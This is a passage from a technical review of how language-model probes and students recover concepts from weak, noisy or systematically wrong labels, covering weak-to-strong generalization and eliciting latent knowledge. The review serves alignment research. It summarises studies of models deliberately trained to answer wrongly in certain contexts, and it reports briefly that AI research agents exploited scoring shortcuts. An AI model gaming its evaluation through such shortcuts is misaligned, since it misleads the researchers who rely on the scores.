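| Objects → house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

In the letters experiment, more pretraining helped at first and then hurt. The later checkpoints may have become too specialized in the old tasks, which differ a lot from the new ones. That would be a different mechanism from the one in the theory.

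*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from copies of the language model OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the copy with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. But the paper's explanation is almost the opposite of slow adaptation: longer pretraining makes the model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has already learned.

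## What if the labels' errors follow another concept?

If labelling errors follow another concept, more labels bring the estimate closer to the labeller's direction instead of the true one. A student trained on these labels can still be more accurate than they are, depending on how much each concept varies in the activations and when training stops.

### Two labellers who are both right 80% of the time

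Suppose the activations form a single Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and a statement is true if its projection onto v is positive. A careless labeller mislabels 20% of statements at random. A biased labeller calls a statement true exactly when its projection onto w = 0.81v + 0.59u is positive, where u is a rival concept perpendicular to v. The angle between w and v is 36°, so the biased labeller also mislabels 36/180 = 20% of statements.

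If we average label times activation, the careless labels give 0.48v plus noise, and the biased labels give 0.80w plus about the same amount of noise. The overlap with v is then:

| Labels n | Careless labeller | Biased labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 409,600 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.81 |

With up to about 15,000 labels, the biased labeller gives the better estimate because random flips don't weaken its signal. A small pilot study could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong labeller.

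A probe that fits the labels too well can reveal the problem. The exact concept direction, v, would agree with either labeller on only 80% of statements. A probe trained on enough biased labels agrees with nearly all of that labeller's labels, including ones it wasn't trained on, so it can't have learned v. This check requires an independent estimate of the labels' accuracy.

Second opinions from people who share the misconception don't help. People with different misconceptions are more useful. If five labellers each follow a different rival concept, and these concepts are all perpendicular to one another, averaging over their pooled labels gives an overlap of 0.95 instead of 0.81.

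### Where the first training step points

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this can push a student towards the concept or away from it. When logistic regression starts from zero weights, its first gradient step is proportional to the average of label times activation. If the activations have covariance matrix Σ and the labels follow w, this average is

√(2/π) Σw / √(wᵀΣw),

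so the first step points along Σw instead of w. It exaggerates whatever part of the labeller's direction has the most variance.

Suppose w = 0.6v + 0.8u, where v is the concept and u is the rival, and the variance is 4 along one of them and 1 in every other direction. The first step points along 2.4v + 0.8u if v has the larger variance, and along 0.6v + 3.2u if u does.

With squared loss and unlimited labels, a direction with variance ψ has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of its final weight after training for a time t. The student's accuracy on the true labels is then:

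| Training time t | Concept has variance 4 | Rival has variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 95% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 55% |
| 1 | 87% | 58% |
| 2 | 83% | 60% |
| Until convergence | 81% | 61% |
| The labels themselves | 81% | 61% |

In both cases, full training returns the student to w, where it only imitates the labeller. Stopping after one step improves on the labels when the concept has more variance than the rival, and does worse than the labels when it has less. In general, the first step multiplies the rival's influence on the output, relative to the concept's, by the rival's variance divided by the concept's. If the variances are equal, training time doesn't affect the direction.

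An analyst can't determine which case applies from the student's agreement with its labels. After one step, the student agrees with its labels 87% of the time in the good case and 92% in the bad one, and agreement rises to 100% in both. About a hundred correct labels would be enough to compare stopping times here, since the accuracies differ by 14 percentage points in one case and 8 in the other, though the smaller difference would be harder to confirm.

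### When stopping early corrects the labels

Oliveira and Paquette calculated how long the useful period lasts for their random-feature networks. The student's error has two parts. One comes from the parts of the target the student hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks during training. The other comes from errors caused by the teacher's particular random features, and it grows as the student copies those errors.

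In their example, the target is a pattern of degree k on a sphere, where a higher degree means finer detail. A teacher with d^a neurons can represent patterns of degree below a, and its errors are concentrated around degree a. The student learns patterns of degree k in a time of about d^(k+1), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a target of degree 2 and a teacher with d³ neurons, the teacher has error of order 1/d. A student that stops after learning degree 2 has error of order 1/d², while one that continues past the teacher's limit reproduces the teacher's errors.

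No choice of stopping time lets the student recover a part of the target that the teacher can't represent. Suppose a pattern of degree 4, which the same teacher can't represent, makes up a fraction of order 1/d of the target. Then the teacher's error and the best student's error are both of order 1/d, so the student can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

A larger teacher can represent both patterns, but the best time to stop training the student may differ between them. With d⁵ neurons and a degree-4 part of order 1/d⁵, the teacher's error is of order 1/d³. The best student's error is of order 1/d⁵, instead of the 1/d⁶ possible for either pattern alone. By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 pattern, it has also copied some of the teacher's errors on the main pattern.

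*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a case where the student does learn what its teacher can't represent. The examples contain easy patterns, which a linear teacher can use, and hard patterns, which appear with either sign and so give it no signal on average. In the paper's simulation, 40% of examples have only easy patterns, 30% have only hard ones, and 30% have both. The teacher has to guess on the hard-only examples, which limits it to 85% accuracy.

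But a nonlinear student can learn the hard patterns from the mixed examples, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. Oliveira and Paquette's student can't do this because the different degrees in their target are uncorrelated.

Oh and colleagues trained students in 2,000 dimensions with three amounts of data:

| Teacher's labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label but was about as accurate as its teacher |
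| 2,000 | The student fitted the labels and became more accurate than its teacher |
| 20,000 | The student became almost perfect early on, then deteriorated |

Up to constants, the boundary between the first two results is at

n p²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) = 1,

where p is the share of mixed examples, ‖ν‖ the size of the hard pattern and σ² the noise variance. This resembles the BBP condition αλ² = 1, with p‖ν‖²/σ² in place of the spike strength. The left side is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000.

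With 20,000 labels, the student soon fits the correctly labelled examples, so their gradients shrink. The wrongly labelled ones then dominate the updates, and the student forgets the hard patterns. Oh and colleagues proved that a good early stopping point exists, but they did not prove that training past it must undo the student's gains.

They also tested altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher with 500 labels, but 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This fits the predicted rise and fall, but the evidence is weak because the students' accuracy had standard deviations of between 1.2 and 4 points across five runs.

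Burns and colleagues found that when a language model learned from a much weaker supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. In these cases, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training increased the recovered share of the performance gap by 15%. The increase was only about 5% when the training loss also rewarded the model for being confident in its own answers, presumably because that loss already reduced imitation of the supervisor.

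### When a penalty changes the direction

With unlimited labels, a ridge penalty γ multiplies the weight along a direction with variance ψ by ψ/(ψ + γ). Like early stopping, this shrinks the weights along low-variance directions most. But a penalty can make a student look better without improving its direction.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze ridge regression where the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. They prove that a student can have a lower squared error than its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. With unlimited labels, the student's weights are the teacher's weights divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the student's penalty. This corrects weights that are too large, but it doesn't change their direction or the sign of any prediction, so the student is no better than the teacher at separating true statements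 from false ones.

A penalty that shrinks some directions more than others can improve the estimated concept direction, even if the teacher used the best possible ridge penalty. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining or a more suitable architecture could provide such a penalty. The penalty must shrink the rival concept more than the intended one, which requires information from the analyst or the pretraining that the labels lack.

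They also describe a student that already represents a hard component shared by many tasks and learns only an easy, task-specific component from the teacher's labels. The student takes a single gradient step, which adds the easy component and leaves the hard one in place.

### When the rival is correlated with the concept

Early stopping can teach a student the rival concept even when every label is correct. Suppose the concept has variance 1, the rival has variance 4, and their projections have a correlation of 0.5. With perfect labels, w = v, so the first training step points along Σv = v + u. A student stopped after this step gives both directions equal weight and is only 77% accurate, while full training would recover v exactly.

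Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied this problem with a ridge penalty. Each input has a core part, which determines the label apart from random noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. In a photograph of a boat, for example, the boat is the core part and the background, which is often blue, is the spurious part. To measure how much the model relies on the background, Bombari and Mondelli replace the boat with an unrelated object and calculate the covariance between the model's output on the altered image and the original label.

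Without a penalty, and with more samples than dimensions, this covariance is zero on average. A small penalty makes it positive, and the covariance then grows with the largest variance in the spurious part and with the correlation between the two parts. A very large penalty brings it back to zero, but only by shrinking all the model's outputs.

The penalty that minimizes ordinary test error leaves some reliance on the spurious part, and raising it slightly would increase that reliance. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for data with many more samples than dimensions and equal variance throughout the core part. Ordinary test data won't reveal the reliance, because the spurious part helps predict labels as long as the test data has the same correlation as the training data. To detect it, an analyst needs examples in which the concept and its rival disagree.

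Removing the penalty may not be enough in a neural network. In a very wide two-layer network with random first-layer weights, the nonlinear part of the activation function provably acts like a ridge penalty. With 2,000 samples in 800 dimensions, a network with tanh activations behaved like linear regression with a penalty of about 0.05, even though it had none. It relied on the spurious part, while a network with an activation function closer to linear barely did.

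They also made the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs less dominant by spreading their variance more evenly across directions. Reliance on the background fell as the largest background variance fell. This can help if the analyst can separate the rival concept from the intended one well enough to rescale it.

### A direction that appears and then disappears

When the label noise is random, unequal variances can also make recovery depend on training time. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) found in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* that a learned direction can emerge from the noise during training and later disappear back into it, which they call a transient BBP transition.

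The linear model has an N × N weight matrix A. For an input x, the correct output is θ(v·x)v, where θ is the signal strength, and the training outputs also contain random noise. The top eigenvector of A + Aᵀ is the estimate of v. Half the input directions have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01, on the scale that sets the training speed.

After a time t, a direction with variance ψ has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of its signal and accumulated noise of relative size (1 − exp(−ψt))/√ψ:

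| Time t | Signal, variance 1 | Noise, variance 1 | Signal, variance 0.01 | Noise, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

At first, the matrix's random starting values hide the signal. The high-variance directions then reveal it, but the low-variance ones later add ten times as much noise. What happens to the concept's eigenvalue depends on the signal strength:

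- A weak signal never produces a separate eigenvalue.
- An intermediate signal produces one only between two times t₁ and t₂, and its overlap with v peaks between them.
- A strong signal produces one that remains separate.

With one sample per dimension, a signal needs θ of at least 1.69 to ever become visible. Even at θ = 6, the eigenvalue appears and later disappears. With one sample per 100 dimensions, the signal needs θ of about 41, even at the best stopping time. If all directions have the same variance, the eigenvalue never disappears once it has appeared. The classification into three cases is a conjecture supported by the numerical calculations.

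The information about v is still in the weights after the eigenvalue disappears. We can write the fully trained matrix in the coordinates where the input covariance is diagonal, then multiply each column by the input's standard deviation in that direction. This makes the noise equal everywhere, and the top left singular vector of the rescaled matrix overlaps with v whenever θ is above about 1.4. Late in training, the failure therefore comes from using the raw weights without rescaling them.

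Coeurdoux and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when the input variances followed a power law, and also in both layers of a small tanh network. In a one-layer attention model, only the value matrix showed it. The key matrix also had separate eigenvalues, but their directions were perpendicular to the correct one. A separate eigenvalue therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept.

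This mechanism needs a matrix of weights. A linear probe has only one weight vector, so late training on noisy labels would reduce its overlap gradually, without a transition. *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) describes a related effect in phase retrieval, where the labels omit the sign of the projection. At about 5.05 samples per dimension, the loss initially curves downwards towards the signal, but this curvature disappears at t = 3 and gradient descent fails to find the signal.

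### When PCA switches to the rival

PCA depends even more on variance than a student after one training step. If a one-step student labels data for a second one-step student, which labels data for a third, and so on, their directions are Σw, Σ²w, Σ³w, etc. These approach the top eigenvector of Σ, which is the direction PCA finds, and the original labels eventually determine only its sign.

If the concept and the rival are perpendicular and uncorrelated, the top eigenvector corresponds to whichever has more variance. In the two-cluster example with 8,192 activations and a concept of strength λ = 1, PCA's overlap with v is 0.58 as long as the rival's spike is clearly weaker. When the rival becomes slightly stronger than the concept, the overlap drops to almost zero and v becomes the second component. The change happens within a few percent of equal variance, and more data makes it sharper.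 This differs from the BBP transition, where more data lets PCA recover a weaker concept.

The switch is gradual when the concept and its rival are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, a concept variance of 4 and unlimited data, the overlap falls from 0.94 to 0.47 as the rival's variance rises from 2 to 6. With or without correlation, keeping several components and using a few reliable labels to choose between them can recover v.

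Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, produced such switches in language models. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews that were each paired with the answers "positive" and "negative". On normal prompts, PCA on the differences within pairs classified the sentiment well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, PCA's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and it classified the prompts by the added word instead.

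Both answers in a pair had the same added word, so subtraction would have cancelled a simple "banana" direction. The model must have combined the word with the answer, as in the exclusive-or labels discussed earlier. Contrast pairs therefore remove shared features only if the model represents them separately from the answer.

Adding a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", had the same effect. PCA recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that the model represented Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the direction could indicate only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

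They found similar failures in contrast-consistent search, another method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a probe to give "yes" and "no" probabilities that add up to 1, and penalizes it for being unsure. A probe can meet both requirements perfectly without tracking truth, because any yes/no property of the questions will do, such as whether the prompt ends in "Banana". The probe can give "yes" probability 1 and "no" probability 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't.

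In a less artificial test, example answers in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them followed Alice's view on new questions about companies. PCA still gave mostly correct answers. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right information.

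### What a person would believe

Christiano and colleagues worry that training will produce a human simulator, which answers as a person would. This is also a rival concept. In the linear example, the human simulator corresponds to the labeller's direction w, and the direct translator corresponds to v. If the training labels contain no mistakes, both fit them equally well, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn.

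The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one possible remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to the AI's internal state. This is meant to disadvantage a human simulator, which ignores whatever people can't observe. But a simulator could use the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider, which would make its answers vary without making them more informative.

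Another remedy is to train only on questions that people can label reliably and hope that the probe generalizes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this with 96 fine-tuned models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Each model answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". For example, when the task was to check an addition problem and the prompt mentioned "Bob", the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

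They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. In the training data, the correct answer was also the answer the model would give, so a probe could have learned either. They measured how much of the gap it recovered between a probe trained on Bob's labels and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts:

| Method | Training data | Gap recovered |
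|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | All questions, including Bob's | 36% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, including Bob's | 15% |

The methods without labels used correct answers only to choose the sign. They did worse when the training data included Bob's contexts, possibly because Bob's errors added a competing concept that varied across the data. On questions of the same difficulty as those in training, logistic regression recovered 89% of the gap.

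Labels still determined what the probes learned. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts didn't switch to Alice's answers in Alice's contexts, even though the models did. Correct labels on easy questions worked here because the models kept a representation of the correct answer in their middle layers, whichever answer they were about to give. Probes on later layers generalized less predictably.

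Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without correcting them. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new pattern was. When they compared randomly chosen hard questions, one from Bob's contexts and one from Alice's, Bob's looked more unusual 95% of the time. This method could warn an analyst that a rival concept is determining the model's answers, though it needs a set of trusted examples for comparison.

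These models are a fairly favourable test because most of them learned Bob's errors through small, low-rank changes to their weights, which probably left the representation of truth from pretraining intact. A model trained from the start to reproduce people's mistakes might have a less prominent truth direction, and easy questions might then not pick it out as well.

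## What do experiments on language models show?

In most experiments on language models, accuracy rises gradually as the number or quality of the labels increases. The results also support the theory's distinction between random and systematic errors. They give much less evidence about thresholds, because few experiments vary the number of labels, and those that do change it in large steps.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

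Most later work builds on the 2023 experiments of Burns and colleagues. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate its best possible accuracy, or ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

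(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student with 70% accuracy therefore recovers half the gap if its supervisor has 60% and its ceiling is 80%. Plain fine-tuning gave:

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | More recovered |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Less recovered |
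| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little benefit |

In the chess result, almost nothing is recovered until the supervisor is large enough. This could be a threshold, but a gradual curve would also start near zero. Changing the supervisor's size also changes both how many errors it makes and what kind. Varying the number of labels for a fixed supervisor would help separate these explanations.

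The confidence loss rewards the student for assigning high probability to its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

One of Burns and colleagues' experiments, on images, is closer to the linear theory. They used an older image classifier, AlexNet, to label 40,000 pictures, then trained linear probes on those labels using the frozen features of two stronger models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2%, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% for the same kind of probe trained on correct labels. A linear probe on these features probably can't reproduce AlexNet's errors exactly, which is the situation Charikar and colleagues analyzed.

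### Labels with the same accuracy but different errors

The clearest test of the theory is a smaller experiment in which Burns and colleagues controlled the type of error. They took a language model's activations for science questions and trained weak supervisors on only the first k coordinates. A student that sees every coordinate can copy such a supervisor perfectly. They trained the students on about 13,000 labels of three kinds:

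| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own errors | The student was hardly better than its supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same label accuracy | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| Random flips added to the labels of a supervisor with 300 coordinates | The student was about as accurate as that supervisor before the flips |

In the third case, the random errors averaged out and the systematic ones remained, as the linear theory predicts. The number of labels stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the random errors average out as labels are added.

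Fine-tuning gave similar results. Burns and colleagues flipped different sets of labels while keeping the total error rate the same. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student quickly learned the errors. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training. In an extreme test, they stated the supervisor's answer in each prompt, which made copying it trivial. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to 5% with it.

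On the original tasks, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people would say.

Random label errors can be more harmful than the errors a model makes itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares labels produced by a Llama model with randomly flipped labels of equal accuracy, using each set as examples in a long prompt for that model. The model's own labels always worked substantially better. The paper suggests this is because they fit the model's understanding of the task.

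This result is consistent with the theory. In the earlier comparison of a careless and a biased labeller, the biased one gave the better estimate up to about 15,000 labels, and a prompt holds far fewer than that. Prompting isn't the same as averaging, but the comparison suggests that the ranking of the two kinds of error could reverse with enough labels.

### Fine-tuning can make a concept more linear

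The theories with fixed features leave out one effect of fine-tuning, which is that it changes the activations. Burns and colleagues measured this by training probes on the final layer of the strong model, averaging over several language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

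Combining the probe with fine-tuning on the weak labels closed 60% of the difference between the probe alone and full fine-tuning. The combination was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly fine-tuned student's own answers. The student's activations therefore contained better information about the true labels than its answers reflected.

In the two-cluster model, if a perfect probe's accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, ‖μ‖ would have grown by about a third. The number of labels averaging needs for the same overlap would fall by a factor of about 1.8, and PCA's threshold by a factor of three. This is only an illustration, because the real probes were not perfect and the activations aren't two round clouds.

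Burns and colleagues probed only the final layer, although middle layers often represent truth better. They also didn't compare the weak labels with random ones, so some of the gain could come from adapting the model to the format of the task. Using the improved activations still requires correct labels for the last step.

### Newer models

Later experiments again find that plain weak-to-strong training helps, but often only a little. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests text classifiers on a different kind of data from their training data:

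| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |

The gaps are only about four percentage points, so a change of 0.1 points in the student's accuracy moves the recovered share by more than two points. The confidence loss did worse than plain training here, recovering 0.5% and 18% of the gaps. The best method used three weak models instead of one and recovered 75% and 86%. Using several supervisors should help when their errors differ, because the errors then partly average out.

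Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen3-4B on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. They then had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. After 800 total hours of agent time, the best method recovered 97%.

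One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, resembles the combination of labelled and unlabelled data in the two-cluster theory. It uses contrast-consistent search to find a candidate truth direction without labels, then chooses the direction's sign using the majority of the weak labels. It gives more weight to training examples on which the direction and the weak label agree. Finally, it adjusts the model so that it prefers the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appear.

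The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the recovered share each time, so their search used information from the correct labels. Some also exploited shortcuts, such as working out which model had written each coding solution. Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods transferred to mathematics and coding tasks. The best method transferred to both, but the other failed on coding.

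Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 78% in the original setting and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production training data. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects weak labels using the strong model's own preferences, and these were too weak on the new data. The researchers suspect that they didn't elicit the preferences properly. Whether or not they did, a method that relies on a concept being prominent in the student can't help much if the concept isn't prominent in what the method measures.

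### Spending a labelling budget

Few of these studies vary both the number of labels and their quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024) did so in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* by giving each experiment a labeling budget, with correct labels costing 1 unit each and weak labels 0.1. Qwen-1.5 0.5B produced the weak labels, and Llama-3 8B trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

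Averaged over five language tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to 64. A mixture was best at 256 to 512, and correct labels alone were best from 1,024. A separate summary of three of the tasks gives the best accuracy for each budget:

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
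| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best choice at a budget of 1,025 still included some weak labels, but only about 4% of the money went to them. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points each time the budget quadrupled.

The changes of strategy are therefore cost trade-offs. If the weak labels' errors were random and we averaged the labels, each weak label would be worth b² of a correct one. At 80% accuracy that is 0.36, more than three times a weak label's price relative to a correct one, so weak labels would be the better purchase at every budget. The best strategy changes when weak labels have systematic errors, because their benefit then levels off as we buy more.

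The earlier biased labeller, who is right 80% of the time, shows how this works. If we average the two kinds of label separately and combine the results with the best weights, the overlap with the concept direction in 4,096 dimensions is:

| Budget | Weak labels only | Half the money on each | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

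The same three regimes appear, although every curve is smooth and the model has no threshold. The boundaries between the regimes also depend on the price of labels. If weak labels cost as much as correct ones, there would be no reason to buy them, but the concept would be just as easy to recover from any given set of labels.

The real boundaries are at much smaller budgets than in this example, probably because a fine-tuned language model starts with far more information than an averaging estimator. The price of 0.1 is also hypothetical and leaves out the cost of training the weak labeller on 8,000 correct labels, about twice the largest budget in the table.

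Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to see how the trade-off changes with model size. The weak labels were 70% accurate. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels elicited most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably elicit the answers from Llama-3 8B. The larger model's activations have 8,192 dimensions instead of 4,096, so it would need more labels if only dimension mattered. It presumably needs fewer because it represents the right answer more prominently.

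GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only 10 examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose suggest several reasons besides size that it might need so few. The service may include its own optimizations, the experiment kept the model's existing output layer instead of adding a new one, and earlier training may have made MMLU especially easy to elicit. The comparison between the two Llama models avoids these problems, but it covers a single task, mostly with three random seeds, and Mallen and Belrose call it weak evidence.

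### Probes trained on flipped labels

Flipping labels deliberately tests the theory more directly, because the experimenter knows the error rate and the errors are random. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 binary classification tasks on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. In one set of experiments, they flipped 0% to 50% of the training labels in steps of five percentage points, and in another, they used 2 to 1,024 correct labels. They scored each probe against correct labels using AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

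The two-cluster model predicts what the first set should look like. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions. With 1,024 labels and ‖μ‖ = 2, averaging gives:

| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted AUC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The predicted curve is nearly flat at low flip rates and falls steeply near a flip rate of one half, so a steep fall at high flip rates would not be evidence of a threshold. An average over 113 tasks would also hide a threshold if the threshold flip rate varied between tasks.

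Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders make probes more robust. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. The theory of sparse directions predicts that a probe would need fewer labels if the concept depended on only a few of these features. To test this, they kept the 128 features, out of about 16,000, whose averages differed most between the two label groups.

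These probes were no better on average than ordinary logistic regression at any flip rate, and they did particularly badly with more label noise. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising on almost all tasks as they used more features, so most of these concepts are probably not sparse enough in this list of features for the theoretical advantage to appear.

They also found natural label errors. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, while English speakers in an earlier check disagreed with 13%. Measured against the models' vote, a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels was about as accurate as the labels themselves. A well-trained probe would normally be more accurate than its labels if their errors were random, so these errors may be partly systematic.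 But the models' vote may also contain errors.

Shuffling the labels tests the extreme case where they carry no information. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) runs this test on probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. With real labels, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.49 over all layers, close to the expected 0.5, but the best layer for each model and writing style scored up to 0.62. An analyst who tries many layers and reports the best can easily mistake such a score for weak recovery.

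### Capabilities that a few examples unlock

Some capabilities appear after far fewer examples than it would take to estimate an unknown direction. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a single example is in many cases enough to bring out a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to the same level takes orders of magnitude more information.

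The measure of information comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Before the model trains on each label, they record how many bits it would take to encode that label using the model's prediction. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a surprising label costs a lot. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the final model:

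excess description length = Σ (cost of each label when first seen) − n × (average cost of a new label after training).

If the labels are coin tosses, each takes about one bit to encode both before and after training, so the difference is close to zero. The model may memorize them, but it learns nothing that helps it predict new labels.

The same calculation shows how much random flips reduce the information in each label. If 30% of labels are flipped, even a model that predicts every true answer needs an average of 0.88 bits to encode each noisy label. Each label therefore provides at most 0.12 bits about the concept, compared with one bit for a correct label. For flip rates near one half, the maximum is about 0.72b² bits, so the number of labels needed again grows as 1/b².

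One example can't locate an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions. At ‖μ‖ = 1, a single correct label gives an overlap of about 1/64, which is no better than a random guess. But choosing one of 1,000 directions that the model already uses takes only about ten bits of information. Elicitation from very few examples therefore seems closer to choosing the sign of an axis that PCA has already found than to finding the axis.

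The model may also learn something simpler than the concept from the example. Donoway and colleagues show in a toy model that learning the answer format produces a rapid early improvement, separate from learning the capability. A model's measured accuracy can rise a lot when it starts answering "A" or "B" instead of writing a paragraph, without any change in how well it represents the right answer.

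*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable parameters instead of the number of examples. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, roughly a hundred times as many, so the transition is gradual. A logistic curve, which rises smoothly and levels off, fitted the results across several model families and sizes. The study did not vary label quality, so it doesn't show the effect of wrong labels.

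### Which theoretical curve fits, and what to vary next

| Result | Closest theoretical case |
|---|---|
| Random flips in Burns and colleagues' probes | Averaging, with no threshold |
| Errors that their student could copy | Convergence to the labeller's direction |
| Budgets in Mallen and Belrose | Smooth curves that level off at different accuracies |
| Shuffled labels | No label signal, b = 0 |
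| One example in *Bits That Count* | A choice among directions the model already has |
| Smallest supervisors on chess | Either a threshold or a gradual curve |

Yao and colleagues' experiments on pretraining checkpoints also fit either kind of curve. In Farquhar and colleagues' work, probes switched to a rival concept, which is a different kind of abrupt change that depends on the concepts' relative variance.

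Most of these tasks probably have an average linear signal, so the theory predicts no threshold for them. The steps in these experiments are also too large to reveal a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of labels by about 39% at a time, while PCA's transition in about 4,000 dimensions spans only about a 20% increase. Mallen and Belrose's budgets in the table increase fourfold at each step.

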